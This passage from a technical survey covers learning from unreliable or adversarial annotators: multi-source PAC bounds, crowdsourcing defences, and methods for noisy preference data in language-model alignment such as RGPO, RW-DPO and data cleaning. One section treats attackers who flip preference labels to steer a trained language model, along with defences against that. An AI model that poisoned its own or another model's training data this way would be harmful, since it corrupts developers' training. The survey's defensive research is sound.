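Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, explain in theory why pooling fails. In their setting, each source supplies m labelled items, and an adversary controls a fraction α of the sources. The adversary may know the training method, and it can change items as well as labels and coordinate all the sources it controls.

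If α is below one half and the honest sources draw similar items, a method that knows which source supplied each item can get arbitrarily close to the best possible error rate, given enough items from every source. A method that pools the data will, for some tasks and adversaries, have an error rate above α/(8(1 − α)) with a probability of more than 5%, however much data it has. At α = 0.1, that is an error rate of 1.4% on a task where some classifier makes no errors.

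Their method is a form of removal. It measures the discrepancy between each pair of sources, so it doesn't need the trusted set that Konstantinov and Lampert compared each source with. It keeps a source if that source is close enough to at least half of the others, then trains on all the data it has kept. If most sources are honest, any source it keeps must resemble at least one honest source, so an adversary whose data is kept can do little harm.

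With k honest sources, the remaining error typically shrinks in proportion to

1/√(km) + α/√m

apart from constants and logarithms. Recruiting more annotators reduces only the first term. For example, 1,000 annotators with eight labels each and 100 annotators with 80 each both supply 8,000 labels. If a tenth of the annotators are corrupt in both projects, the first term is the same, but the second is about three times as large in the project with 1,000 annotators. Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this problem completely, because some error remains unless the number of labels per source grows. Their theory ignores computing time, and measuring discrepancies exactly can be very slow for complex models.

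### When most annotators are dishonest

All these defences fail if most annotators are dishonest and agree with one another. The labels alone then support the wrong explanation at least as well as the right one, much as they do when every answer is inverted. A few trusted answers can show which group to believe.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, study how a developer can use people's quality ratings to find the best items. At least a share α of the raters must be reliable, meaning that their errors are independent and their average ratings rank the items roughly as the developer would. The rest can collude and can know how the reliable raters behave. The developer assigns items to raters at random, limits the number per rater, and rates a few randomly chosen items after everyone else has finished.

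Reliable raters broadly agree, so they form one large cluster. If 40% of raters are reliable, at most two separate clusters can be that large, and the developer can use their own ratings to choose which one to trust. Two raters may not have rated any of the same items, so the algorithm first estimates the missing ratings by looking for groups of raters with the same favourites.

The number of ratings needed from each rater does not grow with the size of the project, but it can still be huge. Suppose 40% of raters are reliable and items are scored for quality from 0 to 1. The developer wants to pick out the better half of the items, with an average quality within 0.1 of the best possible choice. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give 200 ratings by the developer and more than 300,000 by each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues say the second figure can probably be reduced.

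Awasthi and colleagues need far fewer trusted answers to train a classifier, but they assume that a share α of the annotators never make mistakes. They also assume that some classifier of the chosen type is always right and that developers could find one efficiently from correct labels. If about 70% of annotators are perfect, no trusted answers are needed. When α is below one half, about 2/α trusted answers are enough, and when it is close to one half, say 0.4, one is enough.

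The method uses its trusted answers on disputed items. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators are perfect and 60 are adversarial. At most 60 people can be wrong on any item, so if more than 80 agree, their answer must be right. If 80 or fewer agree, the developer gets a trusted answer and drops everyone who got the item wrong. This removes at least 20 adversaries and no perfect annotators, so perfect annotators make up at least half of those who remain.

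*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) relaxes the requirement that some annotators be perfect. The honest annotators, a share α of the total, may make mistakes, but the chance of a mistake must be below α/16 on every item. The rest can behave in any way. Each trusted answer may now remove some honest annotators, but it removes a larger share of the adversaries, so the honest share still rises. The number of trusted answers needed depends on α and the honest error rate, not on the size of the dataset.

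If 40% of annotators are honest, the condition requires their error rate to be below 2.5%. Even if everyone were honest, it would have to be below 6.25%, so the careful annotators in the running example, who are wrong 10% of the time, would never meet the condition. The result shows that learning is possible with a dishonest majority, but its guarantee does not cover an ordinary group of annotators.

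### Caps, random assignment and spot checks

A cap on labels per account is the simplest protection against flooding. Suppose nine careful annotators (p = 0.9) give 1,000 labels each on a two-way choice. These are worth 5,760 correct labels by the earlier formula. If an adversary with p = 0.1 adds 1,000 labels at equal weight, the value falls to 4,096. It falls to 960 if the adversary adds 4,500 labels, and to zero if the adversary adds 9,000. A cap of 1,000 labels per account would prevent the last two cases.

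A cap also limits honest people who work quickly. The developer can keep their extra labels and scale down the weights so that no account's total exceeds a limit, or cap each annotator's influence during training, as Dekel and Shamir do. A very low cap can backfire, because accounts with only a few labels are hard to assess.

Caps do little if one person can open many accounts. Jagabathula and colleagues point out that opening many accounts is harder on paid platforms, where each account needs its own payment details. The developer has less protection on open rating sites.

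Random assignment prevents colluders from gathering on the same items and makes annotators' records easier to compare. In one of Jagabathula and colleagues' real datasets, about 30% of annotators gave the same answer to every item they labelled. If people choose their own items, some of these annotators may have seen only items for which that answer was correct, so a rule that drops them all could remove mostly honest annotators.

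Trusted spot checks work best after annotators have submitted their labels. Adversaries who recognise a fixed set of gold questions can answer those correctly and corrupt the rest. Checking randomly chosen items gives a fair estimate of each account's reliability, but it can miss an attack on a small part of the data. If an account is wrong only on a targeted 2% of its items, 50 random checks have a 36% chance of missing every error. Where items have several labels, the developer can direct further checks to those on which annotators disagree.

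## Preference labels for language models

Developers can use preference labels to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer response A to response B with probability

σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

and r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A leads by one point, people choose it 73% of the time, and if it leads by three points, 95% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version.

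Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It replaces the difference in scores with a margin based on the language model's own probabilities:

d = β[log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]

Here π is a response's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the frozen starting version, and β is a setting that controls how far the model may drift from that version. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log σ(d). Suppose β = 0.1 and training has doubled A's probability and halved B's. The margin d is then 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63.

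If an annotator mistakenly picks the worse of two responses, training pushes the model toward it. A flipped preference label therefore does the same kind of harm as a flipped label in any binary classification task, and many of the earlier methods also apply here. For example, rDPO corrects the DPO loss for a known rate of flipped labels, much as Natarajan and colleagues correct the loss of an ordinary classifier.

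### Errors without an answer key

Most prompts in preference datasets are open-ended, so they rarely have a single correct response. A developer can write gold questions in which one response is plainly worse, but these questions test only whether an annotator can judge easy pairs.

Careful annotators look unreliable when the two responses are about equally good. If 60% of careful annotators would choose response A, a careful annotator matches the majority choice on such pairs only 60% of the time, and someone tossing a coin matches it 50% of the time. Telling them apart takes roughly 150 comparisons, the same as for a weak annotator on gold questions.

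Huang, Zong and colleagues note in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) that very few public preference datasets have several labels per comparison. Only one of the two they used identifies its annotators.

### Weighting by annotator

Huang and colleagues' method, RGPO (Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization), uses a version of Dawid–Skene with three possible answers: A is better, B is better, or the two are tied. It has four steps:

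1. Estimate a confusion matrix for each annotator, together with the probability of each true answer for every comparison.
2. Average the three diagonal entries of each matrix to get the annotator's reliability score, q. Someone who always gives the same answer scores 1/3.
3. Take the most probable answer for each comparison, and drop the comparison if that answer is a tie.
4. Multiply the DPO loss on each remaining comparison by a consensus weight.

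The consensus weight ignores tie votes and counts every other vote in proportion to the annotator's q. If P is the share of the weighted vote for one response, the disagreement is H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P), which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. The weight is

½[1 + tanh((1 − H)/λ)]

where λ is a setting. With λ = 1 and five equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 vote 0.64 and a 3–2 vote 0.51. The weight never falls below 0.5, so even an evenly split comparison counts more than half as much as a unanimous one. The formula also measures only relative reliability within a comparison, so a unanimous vote by poor annotators gets the same weight as one by good annotators.

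Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators, and on 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2. They added it to DPO and two related training methods, SimPO and IPO, and used two base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. RGPO raised 32 of 36 win rates against older GPT-4 models and lowered the other four. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO. Without RGPO, SimPO had performed very badly on HelpSteer2, cutting Llama 3's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 36.9% to 6.1%. With RGPO, the win rate was 26.1%, still below the model's starting point.

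Tests with DPO and Llama 3 on MultiPref show which parts of RGPO matter most. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for response length.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, with every annotator's vote counted equally | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| The same, without the comparisons annotators felt least sure of | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Consensus weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
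| Dawid–Skene labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from better labels, and the consensus weights helped only when combined with them. Removing ties may also have contributed. Dawid–Skene raised the share of ties on MultiPref from 12% to 29%, so RGPO trained on about 1,750 fewer comparisons than ordinary DPO. The ablation doesn't separate the effect of dropping those comparisons from the effect of relabelling the rest.

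The reliability scores need careful interpretation. On MultiPref, the lowest scores, below 0.4, belonged mainly to annotators with very few labels. HelpSteer2 has no annotator identifiers, so the researchers treated each position in the list of answers as one person. RGPO still improved most results there, but a position's score gives little information about any individual annotator.

A method by Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization*, doesn't need repeated labels, because it estimates annotators' reliability while the language model trains. If the model gives the chosen response a probability f of being the better one, and the annotator's reliability is p, the label is correct with probability

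fp/[fp + (1 − f)(1 − p)]

Each label is weighted by the probability that it is correct, given the annotator's accuracy p and the model's prediction, and the opposite choice gets the remaining weight. If the model gives each response a 50% chance of being better, a label from an annotator with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.9. If the model gives the chosen response a 10% chance, that weight falls to 0.5. For an annotator with p = 0.6, it falls from 0.6 to 0.14. Each annotator's p is then updated to the average weight of their labels.

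Cao and colleagues report that this raised win rates by up to 7.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and 5.4% on Arena-Hard. They also prove that repeated updates converge to the annotators' true reliabilities, but only if the model's preference probabilities are already perfectly calibrated.

### Weighting by comparison

If a dataset has no annotator identifiers, a developer can still give each comparison its own weight. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, do this with a method they call RW-DPO. If f is the model's probability for the labelled choice, they set the probability of seeing that label to

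wf + (1 − w)(1 − f)

A label with w = 1 trains the model as in ordinary DPO. At w = 0.5, the result is one half whatever the model predicts, so the comparison has no effect on training. At w = 0, training treats the label as reversed.

RW-DPO gives each label a weight and penalizes weights below 1. Without the penalty, it could attribute any mistake by the model to a bad label and lower that label's weight. Training starts with ordinary DPO. The method then measures how strongly the model's margin contradicts each label, relative to the typical spread of the margins. Labels that the margins match, or contradict only mildly, keep a weight of exactly 1. The method lowers the weights of the others and continues training.

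There is a limit to what a single annotation can reveal, even to someone who knows the true preference probabilities. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, half of all labels are flipped at random, and a label favours B. The best guess is that the label was flipped, but it will be wrong 40% of the time, because unflipped labels also favour B that often. In general, the lowest possible error rate is

1/(1 + e^|d|)

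where d is the true margin. The error rate is 10% when people split 90 to 10, and 1% when they split 99 to 1.

Luo and colleagues show that identifying every flip among n comparisons requires a margin of about log n on every pair. For the 19,852 comparisons in their language-model tests, the margin would have to be about 9.9, which means odds of nearly 20,000 to 1 in favor of the preferred response. Real preference data contain many close pairs, so no method can find all the flips from one annotation per pair.

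They also prove that RW-DPO can learn the right preferences in a simpler, linear model even if a fixed share of labels is wrong. The proof assumes that the initial DPO fit points in roughly the right direction. If a minority of annotators consistently favour some irrelevant feature, the initial fit can favour it too, and RW-DPO may never correct this.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on comparisons from UltraFeedback, whose labels are AI-generated. They flipped up to 30% of the labels at random and did three training runs at each flip rate, each with two passes through the data. They used a separate reward model to compare each trained model's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. A score of 50% means the two were equally good.

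| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO, given the true flip rate | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO is another recent method that corrects individual comparisons. Both PLC-DPO and RW-DPO beat DPO trained on clean labels at every flip rate. With 30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO recovered 133% of the gap between ordinary DPO and clean-label DPO. Its score at that flip rate had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across the three runs, so the apparent rise from 53.4% to 55.1% may be chance.

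### Why RW-DPO beat clean labels

Luo and colleagues do not explain this result, but their other measurements suggest that repairing flipped labels was not the main cause. RW-DPO also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped. The proper clean-data oracle for RW-DPO is its own score on unflipped labels, 52.8%. At the three flip rates, it scored only 0.6, 0.9 and 2.3 points higher than that, which could be due to chance.

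RW-DPO also missed most of the flips. With 30% of labels flipped, it lowered the weight of about 30% of the flipped comparisons and 13% of the unflipped ones. About a quarter of the comparisons left at full weight had flipped labels. At the settings tested, the lowest possible weight was about 0.54, so the method could almost ignore a comparison but could not reverse it.

PLC-DPO's results point to the same conclusion. It corrected flipped and unflipped comparisons at the same rate, yet its average win rate was nearly the same as RW-DPO's.

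One possible explanation is that ordinary DPO had not trained for long enough. After one pass through the unflipped data, it scored 37.8% against its own two-pass version, so it was still improving quickly. RW-DPO, with a slightly different setting, had reached 48.8% after one pass. Reducing the influence of comparisons that contradict the model may let the model move away from its starting version faster. Luo and colleagues describe a similar effect in simulations, where a strong penalty can shrink every model and let methods that inflate the results spuriously beat the oracle. Training clean-label DPO for longer, or with other values of β, would test this explanation.

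The unflipped labels may also contain errors and near-ties, which RW-DPO would give less weight at every flip rate, including zero.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. On held-out comparisons with unflipped labels, clean-label DPO identified the preferred response 66.7% of the time. With 30% of training labels flipped, ordinary DPO did so 65.3% of the time and RW-DPO 61.2%. RW-DPO beat the clean-label oracle on response quality, as judged by one reward model, but predicted preferences less accurately than ordinary DPO. Automatic judges can also favour longer responses, and the reported win rates do not adjust for length.

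### Removing or flipping suspect comparisons

RW-DPO's flags were often wrong. In the language-model tests, 24%, 40% and 50% of the labels it flagged had actually been flipped at the three flip rates. Flipping a set of suspect labels increases the number of correct labels only if more than half of the set is wrong. Flipping all the flagged labels would therefore have done harm or, at best, nothing, a risk that removing them would have avoided.

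Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared removal with flipping more broadly. Their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, covers 13 cleaning methods and four datasets. The methods use models or simple rules to filter individual comparisons, without regard to who labelled them. Some use GPT-4o to score the two responses, some use reward models, and others look for uninformative prompts or responses. After cleaning, Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B on the chosen responses and then on the comparisons with DPO. They scored the results with a reward model not used in the cleaning.

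Five methods of finding suspect comparisons each had one version that removed those comparisons and another that flipped their labels, giving 20 pairs of results across the four datasets. Removal produced the higher average reward in 16 of them. It beat training on the uncleaned data in 13 cases, while flipping did so in three.

The best method overall marked a comparison as suspect if most of six reward models predicted a different label. The table shows the average reward.

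| Dataset | No cleaning | Majority vote, removal | Majority vote, flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Yeh and Li read 50 of the comparisons that this method had marked in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a greeting, a vague question, or a request to describe products without any details. Both responses to such a prompt may be bad, and reversing the label does not make either a good example. A wrongly flipped label can also do harm twice in this set-up, because it turns the worse response into a model answer for the first stage of training. Flipping does recover the correct labels when annotators are known to invert every answer.

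The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the comparisons that all six reward models rejected gave an average reward of 3.27, about half the score without cleaning. Majority voting removes all of those comparisons and more, yet it raised the average reward to 8.48. This difference is hard to explain. The main results do not show how much the scores vary between training runs, so part of it may be chance.

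Removal by majority vote also raised the average reward in 11 of 16 tests with four other base models. It did so in all eight tests on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight on the other two datasets. Using one reward model to score data that other reward models cleaned may favour the voting methods, if the models score responses similarly. GPT-4o's verdicts also favoured majority-vote removal, but with ties counted as successes. The benchmark has no ground truth for the labels, so it cannot show how many of the removed comparisons were mislabelled.

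### Defending against deliberate flips

An attacker who flips labels to steer a model can choose comparisons that look ordinary. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) therefore remove or downweight the comparisons that would do the most damage if flipped, instead of trying to identify the flipped labels.

Their theory covers log-linear models, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features. If v is the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected responses, the gradient of the DPO loss is β(σ(d) − 1)v. Flipping the label reverses the signs of v and d, so the gradient becomes βσ(d)v. The difference between the two gradients is βv at every stage of training. A developer can therefore calculate the size of this difference, called the impact score, before training and without knowing which label is correct.

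The hard version of the defence, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons with the highest impact scores. The soft version keeps them but gives the one ranked r a weight of e^(−(K + 1 − r)/τ), so the comparison with the highest score gets the least weight. The soft version is close to removal when τ is small and close to ordinary DPO when τ is large.

Suppose there are N comparisons and the attacker flips at most K of them. After Trim-K, the surviving flips can shift the average gradient by at most

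Kδ/(N − K)

where δ is the highest impact score left in the data. Removing comparisons also shifts the gradient when nobody has attacked, by at most (Kδ + S)/N, where S is the sum of the K highest scores. Yang and colleagues use these limits to bound how far the trained model can end up from one trained by DPO on all the clean data, however long training lasts. The soft version has a similar guarantee.

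Without any defence, the worst attack shifts the gradient by at most S/N. For example, if 1,000 of 10,000 comparisons have an impact score of 1, the rest have a score of 0.1, and the attacker can flip 1,000 labels, this limit is 0.1. Trim-K reduces the limit on the attacker's shift to about 0.011, but removing the data could shift the gradient by up to another 0.11. The combined limit is never below S/N, so this guarantee alone does not show that trimming is better than doing nothing. The actual shift from removal may be much smaller than its limit if the removed comparisons resemble the rest.

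The guarantee also needs an upper limit, K, on the number of flipped labels. If K is too low, the guarantee fails, and if K is too high, the defence discards or weakens more good data. The guarantee assumes that training stays within a bounded distance of the starting model. It does not extend to the large neural networks that developers train.

### Filtering inconsistent annotators

A developer without an answer key can still check whether each annotator's ratings are consistent. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets that used 100-point scales. One annotator had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems.

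The researchers argue that many ratings do not reflect a settled preference, because some people answer without having an opinion and others form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In 44 cases, someone gave clearly different ratings to the same exchange. Based on their own reading of each case, the researchers attributed 57% to having no real opinion and 32% to forming one on the spot.

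They then studied the effect of filtering annotators in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. For each annotator, they divided the variance of ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance among random sets of that person's ratings, and they treated a high ratio as inconsistency. Removing annotators with high ratios changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average.

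On one reading, filtering improves the measurement. Ratings that change with the wording or the occasion are weak evidence of a person's values, and here the inconsistencies did not cancel out, because the inconsistent annotators were more permissive on average. Counting everyone equally would then make the data too lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, so carelessness probably doesn't fully explain them.

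The other reading is that filtering removes a viewpoint. If permissive annotators score as inconsistent more often, dropping them makes the verdicts stricter whether or not their views are sincere. Filtering by agreement scores loses honest dissenters in a similar way. The measure itself is some cause for concern, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator who weighs the details of each privacy prompt gets a higher ratio than one who rates them all as harmful.

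Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so the filter did not single out an obvious social group. Consistency varied gradually across all annotators, so a filter at the median removes many ordinary people rather than isolating a few bad annotators.

Any large cut in the number of annotators would change some verdicts. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, keeping only the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and keeping only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. Dropping a random half would show how many changes to expect from chance. Asking the excluded annotators to rate the same prompts again would help to show whether they are permissive but sincere or have no real opinions, because only sincere annotators should rank the prompts in much the same order both times. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether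 filtering would improve a reward model.

One suggestion for routine projects is to repeat 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. On two-way choices, an annotator who is correct with probability p and makes independent errors gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 82% at p = 0.9, 52% at p = 0.6 and 50% for random answers, so the check barely separates weak annotators from random ones. The rate is also 82% at p = 0.1, because an annotator who inverts nearly every answer is as consistent as a careful one. Swapping the order of the two responses on the repeat would catch annotators who always choose the one shown first.
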